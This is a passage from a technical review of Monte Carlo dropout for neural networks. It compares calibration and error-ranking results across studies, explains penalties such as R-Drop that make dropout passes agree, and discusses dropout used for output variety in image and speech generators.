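| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| CIFAR-10, log loss | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.152 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, accuracy | 55.8% | 57.8% | 57.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, log loss | 2.545 | 2.054 | 1.682 |
| Telling SVHN from CIFAR-10, AUROC | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.924 |

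MC dropout closed about half of the calibration gap between the single network and the ensemble on ordinary images, and about 60% on corrupted ones. It lowered accuracy by half a point on the ordinary images and raised it by two points on the corrupted ones. But an ECE of 0.251 is still very poor, because confidence differed from accuracy by 25 percentage points on average.

On unfamiliar images, MC dropout did no better than the single network. The difference of 0.009 is well within the margin of error. This comparison doesn't test the spread, because Zamyatin and colleagues detected SVHN images by the highest class probability in the mean prediction. They report that the average mutual information between masks and labels, a measure of the spread, rose from 0.022 on CIFAR-10 to 0.122 on SVHN. But the average entropy of the single network's predictions also rose, from 0.073 to 0.480. A rise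 in the spread is useful only if it identifies images that the single network's entropy misses, and these averages don't show whether it does.

The study also has no temperature-scaled network, so it can't show how much of the improvement in calibration a tuned temperature would have given.

### Text classifiers

Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, include temperature scaling in their comparison. They fine-tuned BERT on three tasks. In SQuAD 2.0 it had to decide whether a passage answers a question, in MNLI whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive. The table gives the ECE:

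| | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout off | 0.187 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| Dropout off, tuned temperature | 0.079 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| MC dropout, rate of 0.1 throughout | 0.173 | 0.090 | 0.039 |
| MC dropout, rates of 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.054 |
| MC dropout, separate run with 10 passes | 0.160 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.037 |

On every task, temperature scaling had less than half the ECE of any other method in this table. MC dropout improved average calibration at a rate of 0.1 and in the separate run, but average calibration was worse at the higher rates than with dropout off. On MNLI, MC dropout worsened calibration in one version and improved it in another, and Hossain and colleagues don't explain the difference.

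The MNLI classifiers were also tested on types of text that were not in the training data. Temperature scaling still had the lowest ECE, at 0.021, compared with 0.033 for MC dropout and 0.056 with dropout off. The change in data was mild, and accuracy was higher on the new text, so this result doesn't contradict the 2019 finding that temperature scaling falls behind when data change a lot.

MC dropout made almost no difference to error ranking. The AURC, where lower is better, rose slightly from 0.145 to 0.148 on MNLI and fell slightly from 0.319 to 0.315 on SQuAD. Accuracy on MNLI dropped only a little, from 71.6% to 70.9%, but these are weak classifiers. A model of the same size scored about 84% on MNLI in the original BERT paper.

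Temperature scaling can look worse than it is when a system uses a fixed confidence threshold. With MC dropout, 2,316 of the 5,937 SQuAD answers had at least 90% confidence, but only 70% of those were right. With temperature scaling, no answers reached 90%. Confidence that high had little justification, because the classifier's accuracy was far below 90% on every large group of answers. Hossain and colleagues nevertheless treat the loss of coverage as a drawback.

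### Does the spread rank errors better than confidence?

The mean prediction's confidence reflects the spread only indirectly. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, tested the spread directly. Their network identifies molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. It ranks up to 256 candidate molecules for each spectrum. The top candidate is correct only about 12% of the time, so it is useful to know which answers to discard.

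They ran MC dropout with 50 passes at the dropout rate used in training, 0.3, and compared it with an ensemble of five networks. The table gives the AURC, rescaled so that 0 is perfect ranking and 1 is random. An answer counts as correct in the "top 1" columns if the true molecule comes first, and in the "top 20" columns if it is among the first 20.

| Measure of uncertainty | MC dropout, top 1 | Ensemble, top 1 | MC dropout, top 20 | Ensemble, top 20 |
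|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the first candidate | 0.397 | 0.366 | 0.527 | 0.498 |
| Entropy of the mean prediction | 0.369 | 0.347 | 0.388 | 0.359 |
| Average entropy of the passes or networks | 0.373 | 0.364 | 0.407 | 0.407 |
| Mutual information | 0.464 | 0.438 | 0.516 | 0.485 |
| Number of candidates | 0.509 | 0.548 | 0.370 | 0.390 |

Mutual information, which measures only disagreement, ranked errors worse than plain confidence in the top-1 test. In both tests it was clearly worse than the entropy of the mean prediction, which combines disagreement with the average entropy. Most of the combined score's success came from the average entropy. With MC dropout, adding disagreement to it improved the top-1 result only from 0.373 to 0.369. The entropy of one deterministic pass might therefore do nearly as well, but Jürgens and colleagues don't report it.

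In the top-20 test, the number of candidates ranked errors better than MC dropout's entropy did. Spectra with few candidates are easy, and the count identifies them without an uncertainty estimate.

The random passes were more useful when the measure of disagreement matched the task. For the top-20 test, Jürgens and colleagues also measured how much the ranks of the 20 leading candidates varied from pass to pass. This measure scored 0.327, the best result for MC dropout. Part of its advantage comes from list length, since ranks vary more in longer lists. But the measure still worked, at least for the ensemble, when every list had the maximum length.

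MC dropout seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly here. The mean of 50 passes ranked the right molecule first for 11.67% of the spectra. The five ensemble members, one of which was the MC dropout network, had an average individual accuracy of 11.83%.

### A high ranking score can mislead

Medical imaging studies often report very high scores for how well uncertainty identifies errors. In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) used MC dropout, with 20 passes and a dropout rate of 0.2, on two networks that mark brain tumours in the scans of 126 patients. The AUROC for ranking wrong voxels (the small cubes that make up a scan) above correct ones was 0.977 and 0.975 for the two networks using the entropy of the mean prediction, and 0.981 and 0.969 using mutual information. Turning dropout on changed the Dice scores, which measure overlap with the true tumour,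 by less than 0.01.

These AUROC values are less impressive than they look, because most of a scan is easy background. In this study 98.5% of voxels had a tumour probability below 0.05. Suppose 98% of the correctly marked voxels are background with almost no uncertainty, and all the errors are near the tumour. An uncertainty score that is no better than chance near the tumour would still have an AUROC of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99.

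Wong and colleagues warn that a high AUROC can hide bad calibration. One of their networks had an AUROC of 0.977 but an ECE of between 0.14 and 0.23 in each of three tumour regions. Their main example is the other network, which had an ECE of 0.915 for one region, but that figure can't be right if the Dice score of 0.714 for the same region is correct. The ECE is never larger than the average distance between the predicted probability and the truth, which is at most 0.5 for a correctly classified voxel and at most 1 for a wrong one. An ECE of 0.915 would therefore mean that at least 83% of the voxels in the calculation were wrong, and the Dice score could then be no higher than about 0.3. The tumour regions may have been mixed up in one of the calculations.

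Uncertainty also helped identify patients whose tumours were segmented less accurately. For the first network, the median Dice score for the whole tumour was 0.835 in the quarter of patients with the highest average entropy and 0.925 in the quarter with the lowest. A hospital could use average entropy to decide which scans a radiologist should check first. But Wong and colleagues don't report how well the entropy of the deterministic pass does at either task, so we can't tell from their results whether the other 19 passes were worth running.

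### How the evaluation rate sets the size of the spread

Raising the evaluation rate from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the variance between passes by 2.25, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies it by 9, according to the earlier formula for a unit that adds up its inputs. The factor is the same for every input, so the rate changes the size of the uncertainty estimates but not how they rank the inputs. In a nonlinear network the ranking can change too, but the rate still affects the overall size of the estimates.

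This makes the rate critical when someone converts the spread into a probability of being right. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* does so for language models that solve mathematical word problems. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a solution with dropout off.
2. The researchers switch dropout on and run the model several times over this same text, without letting it write anything new.
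3. At each token (a word or part of one) of the final answer, they calculate the mutual information between the masks and the model's predictions.
4. The confidence is 1 minus the mutual information, or 0 if that is negative, averaged over the answer's tokens.

Accuracy is unaffected because the answer comes from the deterministic pass. But the method can't detect whether the model's reasoning would have led to a different answer under another dropout mask.

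These are the ECEs for Llama-3.1-8B from the search over rates described earlier, along with the model's accuracy on the test problems:

| | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 0.10 | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.308 |
| Rate of 0.15 | 0.510 | 0.480 | 0.143 |
| Rate of 0.20 | 0.576 | 0.569 | 0.141 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 83% | 35% |

A higher dropout rate makes the passes disagree more, which lowers confidence in nearly every answer. That helps on GSMHard, where most answers are wrong, but does serious harm on the other two datasets, where most are right. The best rate also differed between models. Tuning the rate therefore seems to work largely by matching average confidence to accuracy, which requires problems with known answers. Improvement from tuning isn't evidence that the spread between passes separates right answers from wrong ones.

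With the rate chosen in this way, MC dropout had the lowest ECE in six of the 15 combinations of model and collection, including all five with GSMHard. In eight of the other nine, averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in the written solution gave the lowest ECE, and this method takes no extra passes.

Unlike those alternatives, though, MC dropout was tuned on labelled problems. Temperature scaling is a fairer comparison because it also learns from labelled problems. Applied to the probabilities of the answer's tokens, it had a lower ECE than MC dropout in 13 of the 15 combinations. It used more labelled problems than MC dropout, at least 700 per collection, but the researchers found that 50 were often enough for a large improvement.

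They also measured how many passes the method needs. The entropy of the mean prediction rose with the number of passes and levelled off after about five, while the average entropy of the passes hardly changed. Some rise is inevitable, because the mutual information estimated from *T* passes can't exceed ln *T*. The limit is 0 for one pass, 0.69 for two and 1.61 for five. With two passes, this method therefore can't give a confidence below 0.31, however much the passes disagree.

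### Dropout added after training

Inserting dropout into a finished network avoids retraining, but nothing in training has then kept the spread to a sensible size.

In *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Networks* (2023), Ledda, Fumera and Roli studied dropout inserted after training, mainly in networks that predict numbers. They found that it could compete with dropout used throughout training, but only if the spread was rescaled. The scale that gave the best log loss did not always give the best calibration.

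An engineer can fit the scale, *s*, on validation data. Let *e* be the error of the prediction on one input and *V* the variance between passes. If the errors follow a bell curve with variance *sV*, the log loss is lowest when *s* is the average of *e*²/*V*. For three inputs with variances of 1, 1 and 4 and squared errors of 4, 2 and 12, the ratios are 4, 2 and 3, so *s* is 3. The engineer multiplies every variance by 3, or every standard deviation by about 1.7.

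Rescaling also allows a low dropout rate, which disturbs the mean prediction less, because the small spread it produces can be scaled up. But a single factor can't change how the inputs rank by uncertainty, so rescaling won't help if the spread is small where the errors are large.

Several of the studies above added dropout after training. Zamyatin and colleagues say they trained their image network without dropout and switched it on only for testing, which they describe as common practice. The better of the two brain tumour networks also had dropout added after training. Its uncertainty estimates ranked its errors about as well as the other network's did, which was trained with dropout. But the two networks also differ in design and accuracy, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training with dropout.

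Another option is to use only the order of the spreads, not their size. Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, do this when they train a small language model to imitate a larger one. They skip a training step when the large model's spread is high compared with its own earlier values and the small model's is low. Because many language models come with dropout disabled, the researchers set the rate in the attention layers to 0.1 while they measure the spread, normally with three passes.

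In a test of two large models, leaving dropout on gave a spread above zero for all 500 texts, and the probability of the most likely next token moved by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. One of the two was a GPT-2 model, a family trained with dropout at a rate of 0.1, so the result may not carry over to models trained without dropout. The spread could also be above zero without being a usable measure of uncertainty.

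A more relevant test compared the large model's factual accuracy on texts where the method would skip the step and texts where it wouldn't. Another language model scored accuracy from 0 to 100, giving 25.2 for the first group and 28.6 for the second. The difference is in the expected direction but small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.06), and a second test gave *p* = 0.26. Measuring the spread with three passes made training take 42% longer on an instruction-following task and up to 170% longer on code.

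### Rates for each layer and fixed masks

Some layers tolerate much more noise than others, so using one dropout rate for a whole network is crude. *Rate-In* (Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2025) sets the rate separately for each layer and each input while the network is in use. Without needing correct answers, it measures how much information a layer's output loses under dropout and adjusts the rate until the loss is close to a chosen target. In the paper's tests on medical images, this gave better calibration than fixed rates without reducing predictive performance. The engineer still has to choose the target, which affects the size of the spread much as the rate does.

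*Masksembles* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2021) replaces dropout's random masks with a small fixed set, used in both training and testing, so each subnetwork gets regular training, unlike in ordinary dropout. The engineer also controls how much the masks overlap. If they overlap completely, all the subnetworks are the same. If they don't overlap at all, the subnetworks share no units and behave like a deep ensemble of smaller networks. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Durasov and colleagues report results close to those of deep ensembles with a fraction of the computing resources.

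However, a fixed set of members that share weights may disagree too little to be useful. Zamyatin and colleagues mainly studied BatchEnsemble, which gives each member its own learned scaling of one shared set of weights. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement between its members, measured by mutual information, was only 0.002, compared with 0.022 for MC dropout and 0.037 for the deep ensemble. Its ECE was 0.032, almost the same as the single network's 0.034. Plain MC dropout was better calibrated and took 18 minutes to train, compared with just over an hour for BatchEnsemble.

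## Can training bring single passes closer to their mean?

Training can bring single passes closer to their mean if the loss includes a penalty that grows with the difference between random passes on the same input. In most published tests, this penalty made the deterministic pass slightly more accurate. But it also shrinks the spread that Monte Carlo dropout uses to measure uncertainty, and there seem to be no published tests of how useful the spread is afterwards.

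### Three penalties for disagreement

*Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* aims to close the inference gap. Its loss is the usual log loss of random passes plus

*λ* × ‖*μ* − *d*‖²

where *μ* is the mean of the output probabilities over all masks, *d* is the output of the deterministic pass, ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared differences over the classes, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Computing *μ* would take too many passes, so in practice the method replaces it with *f*, the one random pass that training has already run. This changes what the penalty does. Expanding the square as before gives

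E[‖*f* − *d*‖²] = ‖*μ* − *d*‖² + *V*

where *V* is the variance between passes, added up over the classes. The practical version therefore penalises the spread as well as the gap.

*Fraternal dropout* leaves out the deterministic pass. Żołna, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Fraternal Dropout*, run each example twice with different masks, average the two log losses and add

*κ*/*m* × ‖*s*₁ − *s*₂‖²

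where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores before the softmax, *m* is the number of classes and *κ* sets the strength. The squared distance averages 2*V*, where *V* is now the variance of the scores. Żołna and colleagues prove that 2*V* is at most four times the practical expectation-linear penalty on the same outputs. The identity above gives a tighter factor of two.

*R-Drop* also compares two random passes, but it uses their probabilities. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, define the loss as

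−ln *P*₁(*y*) − ln *P*₂(*y*) + *α*/2 × [KL(*P*₁, *P*₂) + KL(*P*₂, *P*₁)]

where *y* is the true class and KL(*P*, *Q*) is the sum of *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) over the classes. Scores of (2, 0) and (5, 3) give the same probabilities, so R-Drop doesn't penalise the difference between them, whereas fraternal dropout does.

Random passes can agree with each other without agreeing with the deterministic pass. For example, suppose a unit with an activation of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5 feeds a layer that outputs |*x* − 1|, which two ReLUs can compute. A random pass sends 0 or 2 to that layer, and the output is 1 either way. The deterministic pass sends 1, and the output is 0. Only the expectation-linear penalty detects this gap, because the random passes have zero spread. Liang and colleagues prove that R-Drop limits the difference in loss between the deterministic pass and the random passes, but only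 for a linear model.

### One R-Drop update

A network might be learning to tell cats, dogs and rabbits apart, and the next picture shows a cat.

1. Put two copies of the picture in the batch and run them with separate masks. One pass gives probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the other (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).
2. Add the two log losses: −ln 0.7 − ln 0.5 = 0.357 + 0.693 = 1.050.
3. Compute the divergence in each direction. The first is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.085, and the reverse is 0.092. Their average is 0.089.
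4. Multiply the average by *α* and add it to the log losses. With *α* = 5, the value that Liang and colleagues used for translation, the penalty is 0.443 and the total is 1.493.
5. Adjust the shared weights to lower this total, using the gradients from both passes.

A strong penalty can outweigh the label in one of the passes. At *α* = 5, the gradient for the "cat" score is +0.64 in the first pass and −1.54 in the second, so the update lowers the score in the more confident pass, although that pass is right, and raises it in the other. At *α* = 1, it raises both. If both passes had confidently predicted "dog", the penalty would be close to zero, and only the log loss would correct them.

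### What the penalties did for accuracy

The expectation-linear experiments measured both the deterministic pass and the mean of 100 random passes. These are the test errors:

| | Deterministic, no penalty | Mean prediction, no penalty | Deterministic, with penalty | Mean prediction, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers of 1,024 ReLUs | 1.19% | 1.04% | 1.03% | 1.05% |
| MNIST, two layers of 8,192 ReLUs, max-norm | 0.99% | 0.96% | 0.87% | 0.92% |
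| CIFAR-10 | 12.82% | 12.16% | 12.20% | 12.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.22% | 36.01% | 36.25% | 36.10% |

With the penalty, the deterministic pass did about as well as averaging had done without it, or better. The penalty improved averaging little or not at all. A larger *λ* kept narrowing the gap on the CIFAR datasets, but beyond some point accuracy stopped improving.

Fraternal dropout gave small gains in language modelling. It lowered test perplexity on Penn Treebank from 58.8 to 58.0, or from 57.3 to 56.8 after a further round of training, and on Wikitext-2 from 65.8 to 64.1. The Penn Treebank gain from 58.8 to 58.0 is less certain, because ten ordinary runs with different seeds averaged 58.3 and the best reached 58.05. In a search over about 400 random settings, the best fraternal and expectation-linear networks tied on the validation data.

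R-Drop reported larger gains, all for the deterministic pass. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Ordinary training | R-Drop |
|---|---|---|
| German to English, small dataset (BLEU) | 34.64 | 37.25 |
| English to German, large dataset (BLEU) | 29.12 | 30.91 |
| Eight language-understanding tasks, BERT-base (average score) | 82.85 | 84.06 |
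| Wikitext-103, basic Transformer (perplexity, lower is better) | 26.62 | 24.94 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 (accuracy) | 83.97% | 84.38% |

Liang and colleagues checked that the gain did not come just from running every example twice. Two passes per example without the penalty scored only 34.93 BLEU on the small German dataset. Comparing three passes instead of two raised the score only slightly, to 37.30. The penalty's strength, *α*, also mattered, with *α* = 1 scoring 36.05 and *α* = 10 scoring 36.95. For the language-understanding tasks, they tuned *α* for each task and reported scores on the development sets, so some of that gain may come from the tuning.

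The doubled batch requires more computation per step, and training takes longer to converge. With half as many examples per batch to compensate, R-Drop reached 34.91 after 90 minutes, compared with 34.54 for ordinary training at that point. R-Drop reached 36.39 after 300 minutes.

### Later tests of R-Drop

Later work has mostly used R-Drop as one of many ways to regularise a network. *LoRA Meets Dropout under a Unified Framework* (2024) adds R-Drop's penalty to LoRA, which fine-tunes a large model by training a small number of extra weights. Wang and Hu (2023), in *R-Block*, adapt R-Drop to image networks by giving the two passes complementary masks, so that regions dropped in one are kept in the other. On CIFAR-100, ordinary dropout lowered the accuracy of an 18-layer network from 71.28% to 70.47%, while R-Block raised it to 72.35%. These figures are the best validation accuracy at any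 point in training, so they somewhat overstate the accuracy of every method.

In *AttentionDrop* (2025), R-Drop beat ordinary dropout by 0.7 BLEU on English-to-German translation, less than the 1.8 BLEU gain in the original R-Drop paper. On CIFAR-10, it beat ordinary dropout by 0.6 percentage points.

### Dropout distillation

Another approach keeps the trained network fixed and trains a second one, the student, to reproduce its mean prediction in a single deterministic pass. *Dropout Distillation* (Rota Bulò, Porzi and Kontschieder, 2016) starts the student from the original network's weights. Each training step runs the original network on an input with one random mask and adjusts the student towards that output, so the method needs no labels.

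The student can learn the average over all masks from one random mask per training step. By the same identity as before, its expected squared error against a random pass is (*μ* − *q*)² + *V*, where *q* is the student's output. The spread *V* belongs to the original network, so the student can lower the loss only by moving *q* towards *μ*. The same holds for the KL divergence from a random pass to the student, with mutual information in place of *V*. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reports the related result that students of Bayesian networks did better than students of deterministic ones, even when each target came from a single sample.

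These are some of the 2016 test errors, with 100 passes for the mean prediction:

| | Deterministic pass | Mean prediction | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "Quick" network | 18.15% | 16.78% | 17.20% |
| CIFAR-10, all-convolutional network | 11.20% | 10.60% | 10.80% |
| CIFAR-100, all-convolutional network | 32.46% | 30.99% | 32.07% |
| MNIST, dropout in one place | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.67% |

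The student got about two thirds of the benefit of averaging on CIFAR-10 and about a quarter on CIFAR-100. Some of this may come from the 30 extra rounds of training, since Rota Bulò and colleagues did not give the original network the same amount of extra ordinary training. A smaller student of the "Quick" network, with about 40% fewer parameters, had an error of 18.02%, still slightly below that of the full network's deterministic pass.

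*Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization* directly compared its penalty with distillation on the all-convolutional networks and found almost no difference. The penalty gave 10.86% on CIFAR-10 and 35.10% on CIFAR-100, while distillation gave 10.81% and 35.07%.

### What happens to a single random pass?

None of these papers reports single-sample accuracy after training with a penalty. Żołna and colleagues came closest when they tested random passes on their ordinary Penn Treebank network. Its perplexity was 89.2 with one mask, 62.1 for the mean of 50 passes and 58.8 with dropout off, so a penalty could have improved the single pass considerably. But they did not run the same test on the network trained with fraternal dropout.

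Ordinary dropout training already minimises the average loss of single passes on the training data. If it reaches the minimum, adding a penalty that pulls single passes toward their mean can't lower that loss further. The penalty could then improve single passes only on new data, by reducing overfitting.

The linear unit that estimates an average makes the trade-off visible. It adds up 10 equal weights, the dropout rate is 0.5 and the true value is 5. The fraternal penalty here is the squared difference between two passes, with a strength of 1:

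| | Mean prediction | Spread (variance) | Squared error of the mean | Expected squared error of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dropout training | 4.55 | 2.07 | 0.21 | 2.27 |
| With the fraternal penalty | 3.85 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 2.81 |

The passes are closer together but further from the correct value. This unit can reduce its spread only by shrinking its output. A large network can reduce spread in better ways, such as by distributing a contribution over many units, which may be why the penalties help in practice.

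| Method | Deterministic accuracy | Single-sample accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation-linear dropout | Higher in its tests | Not reported | Penalised, along with the gap |
| Fraternal dropout | Slightly higher in its tests | Not reported | Penalised |
| R-Drop | Higher in its tests | Not reported | Penalised |
| Dropout distillation | Usually higher for the student | Unchanged in the original network | Unchanged in the original network, none in the student |

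### Does agreement ruin the uncertainty estimate?

R-Drop penalises the KL divergence between two passes with independent masks. The expected divergence is at least the mutual information between mask and label, so pushing the penalty towards zero also pushes the mutual information towards zero. In the cat example the mutual information is 0.022, and it would be zero if the two passes gave the same probabilities.

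A smaller spread isn't necessarily a worse one. What matters is whether it still separates wrong answers from right ones. Here are three things that could happen to a network's typical standard deviation between passes:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 0.10 | 0.20 | |
| Everything halves | 0.05 | 0.10 | Same ranking, and rescaling restores the size |
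| Mostly right answers shrink | 0.02 | 0.18 | Clearer than before |
| Everything shrinks to the same level | 0.02 | 0.02 | Gone |

If the spread halves on right and wrong answers alike, or shrinks mostly on right ones, the penalty has removed only disagreement that doesn't help to tell wrong answers from right ones. In some networks, most of the disagreement is of this kind. In *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025), the spread was no wider in a gap in the training data, even though errors there were high, so shrinking it would lose no useful information.

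If disagreement between passes shrinks to the same level on all inputs, the penalty has removed informative disagreement, which arises when subnetworks have learned different things and an unfamiliar input exposes the difference. The penalty acts only on training examples, most of which a trained network gets right, but it can still affect unfamiliar inputs because all inputs share the same weights. One easy way to make passes agree is to store the same feature in many units, and *PerNodeDrop* (2025) criticises R-Drop for possibly encouraging this redundancy. Nearly every mask can then give the same wrong answer. *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does not test agreement penalties, but it describes a similar danger, that regularising the weights too strongly can leave MC dropout with overly similar subnetworks and overconfident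 predictions.

No published study seems to have tested how well the spread ranks errors or detects unfamiliar inputs after training with any of the three penalties. The closest measurement is in *AttentionDrop*, where R-Drop lowered the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 4.5% to 3.8%. But calibration concerns the predicted probabilities, and a network can be well calibrated even if its spread is useless. A proper test would train the same network at several values of *α* and check whether mutual information still identifies errors that the entropy of the deterministic pass misses. Showing that the spread is above zero, as Sengupta and colleagues did for two language models, wouldn't be enough.

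Distillation avoids the conflict if the engineer keeps the original network. The student can't replace that network because it learns only the mean prediction, and confident passes that disagree can have the same mean as passes that are all undecided. The student can therefore learn the total uncertainty but not how much of it came from disagreement. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that students of small classifiers closely matched their teachers' entropy. This result is consistent with students learning the total uncertainty, but it doesn't measure disagreement.

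The student needs a second target to keep that information in a single pass. *FoMo X* (2026) adds one for an outlier detector. It runs the frozen detector several times with dropout on, computes the standard deviation of the outlier probability, and trains a small extra output to predict the logarithm of that standard deviation. One pass can then estimate the spread at test time. The estimate can only be as informative as the spread it is trained to predict, so it is worth checking first that the original network's spread is informative.

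## When is a single random pass wanted for its own sake?

A single random pass is useful when a task has several valid answers and the user wants one of them, or a varied set to choose from. Averaging would blend the answers. Systems that learn by trial and error can also use the randomness to explore. Some early image and speech generators relied on dropout for variety, but newer ones use other sources of randomness.

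### Why the average of valid outputs can be invalid

Suppose a network must fill in a missing pixel that is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). If it always outputs the average, 0.5, its squared error is 0.25. If it picks 0 or 1 at random, it is right half the time and its expected squared error is 0.5. The average has the lower error, as proved earlier, but it produces a grey pixel when the real one is always black or white.

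Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*, explain that training on squared error produces blurry images because the average of all plausible outputs minimises that error. Training on absolute error produces the median instead, which gives greyish colours when several colours are plausible. Researchers therefore evaluate image generators by measuring how realistic single outputs are and, separately, how much the outputs for one input differ.

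### Dropout as the only noise in pix2pix

Pix2pix, by Isola and colleagues, turns one kind of image into another, such as a map into an aerial photograph. It trains a generator together with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator's loss combines the discriminator's output with the absolute difference between the generated and real images. The sharpness of the results comes from the discriminator. People took 18.9% of the aerial photographs for real ones, compared with 0.8% when the generator trained on absolute error alone.

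"Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks" first tried to vary the generator's outputs by feeding it random numbers, but the generator learned to ignore them. The paper then used dropout in several layers as the only noise and left it on at test time. The outputs still varied only slightly, and the paper left open how to get more variety.

The loss probably explains this. Each training input has one real image, and the loss compares every random pass with that image. Absolute error is convex, so variation between passes never helps to reduce this part of the loss. Variation could in principle help against the discriminator, but *Toward Multimodal Image-to-Image Translation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) argues that training does little to make the generator use its noise.

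BicycleGAN, the successor to pix2pix, gives the generator a random code of eight numbers and trains another network to recover the code from the finished image. Recovery fails if different codes produce the same image, so the generator has to use the code. The table shows results for turning maps into satellite images. Variety is the average perceptual distance between pairs of outputs for the same map. In the last row, it is the average distance between random real images.

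| | Variety | Share of images that people took for real |
|---|---|---|
| pix2pix with added random numbers | 0.013 | 27.9% |
| cAE-GAN, a simpler method with a code | 0.204 | 13.6% |
| BicycleGAN | 0.110 | 34.3% |
| Real images | 0.262 | 50% |

The first row doesn't measure dropout alone, because Zhu and colleagues also added random numbers to the input. In the second row, cAE-GAN's outputs varied the most but looked the least real, so variety alone is a poor target.

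Many later systems use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. *Improving Image-to-Image Translation via a Rectified Flow Reformulation* (2026) describes diffusion as a way to handle inputs with several valid outputs, but notes that its many steps can require a lot of computation. In *One-to-Many*, Shimotsumagari, Uchida and Takezaki (2026) combine a related method with a random code, so that different codes give different images for the same input. Even with random starting noise, diffusion models can produce redundant images for one prompt, according to *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026).

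### Why Tacotron 2 kept dropout on

People can read the same sentence aloud in many ways. Google's Tacotron systems generate speech as a series of short frames, each describing the strength of the sound at different frequencies. They predict each frame from the text and the frames before it. The previous frame first passes through a small two-layer "pre-net" with a dropout rate of 0.5.

In *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, the Tacotron 2 paper, Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017) left dropout on only in the pre-net when generating speech, "in order to introduce output variation". Each frame feeds into the next, so small differences caused by the dropout masks can grow into different readings of the same text. The text itself doesn't pass through the pre-net, which probably helps to keep the words intact.

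Listeners rated Tacotron 2's speech 4.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.58 for professional recordings. Each synthetic clip came from one random pass, so the ratings show that a single sample can sound good. They don't show that dropout helped, because Shen and colleagues didn't test the model with dropout off or measure how much repeated readings differed. Dropout also didn't prevent the over-smoothing caused by training on squared error. To compensate, the researchers trained the network that turns spectrogram frames into sound on the smoothed frames, which raised the rating from 4.36 to 4.53.

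Besides adding variety, the noise may have helped the model generalise. *Tacotron* (Wang, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues, 2017) calls pre-net dropout critical for this in the original system, because it helps the network deal with several plausible outputs. Kastner and Courville (2022) found in *R-MelNet* that a different speech model also needed noise when generating. They added Gaussian noise to its inputs and averaged the predictions from up to 100 noisy copies at each step. Without noise, the model often got stuck partway through the text. More noise often made it more stable but reduced the sound quality.

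Later speech systems vary their output in other ways. Meng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Speech Synthesis without Vector Quantization*, describe some that pick each piece of sound at random from predicted probabilities and others that start from random noise. Their system predicts a mean and a variance at each step and samples from the distribution they define, so it can learn how much to vary at each point, whereas Tacotron 2's dropout rate is fixed.

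The right amount of variety depends on the product. *FreyaTTS* (2026), a paper on a Turkish speech system, measures the pitch of repeated readings of one prompt. The standard deviation was 74.9 Hz for a model trained on many speakers and 5.0 Hz after fine-tuning on one voice. The larger variation would be a fault in an assistant that should always sound like the same person.

### Random activation functions in a language model

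In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) trained language models with a random choice between two activation functions. For a negative input *x*, the output is either 0 (ReLU) or *x*/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) (SILU), so an input of −1 gives 0 or −0.27. Dropout is a special case in which one of the two functions is always zero.

If the choice of activation function stays random when the model runs, the same prompt can produce different answers. The table shows the quality of single answers from a model with 3 billion parameters. The random version used each function half the time for negative inputs and always used SILU for positive ones.

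| Activation in training and use | Log loss on new text | Average score on 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SILU | 1.974 | 0.515 |
| Random choice | 1.995 | 0.505 |
| ReLU | 2.043 | 0.486 |

The randomness made the result one point worse than with SILU. Switching it off by always using ReLU raised the log loss of the randomly trained model from 1.995 to 2.753. Unlike dropout's deterministic pass, always using ReLU doesn't give the network the average of what it received in training. A closer equivalent would average the two functions, but Lomeli and colleagues don't report testing that. Using only ReLU for the last 5% of training brought the loss with ReLU down to 1.994.

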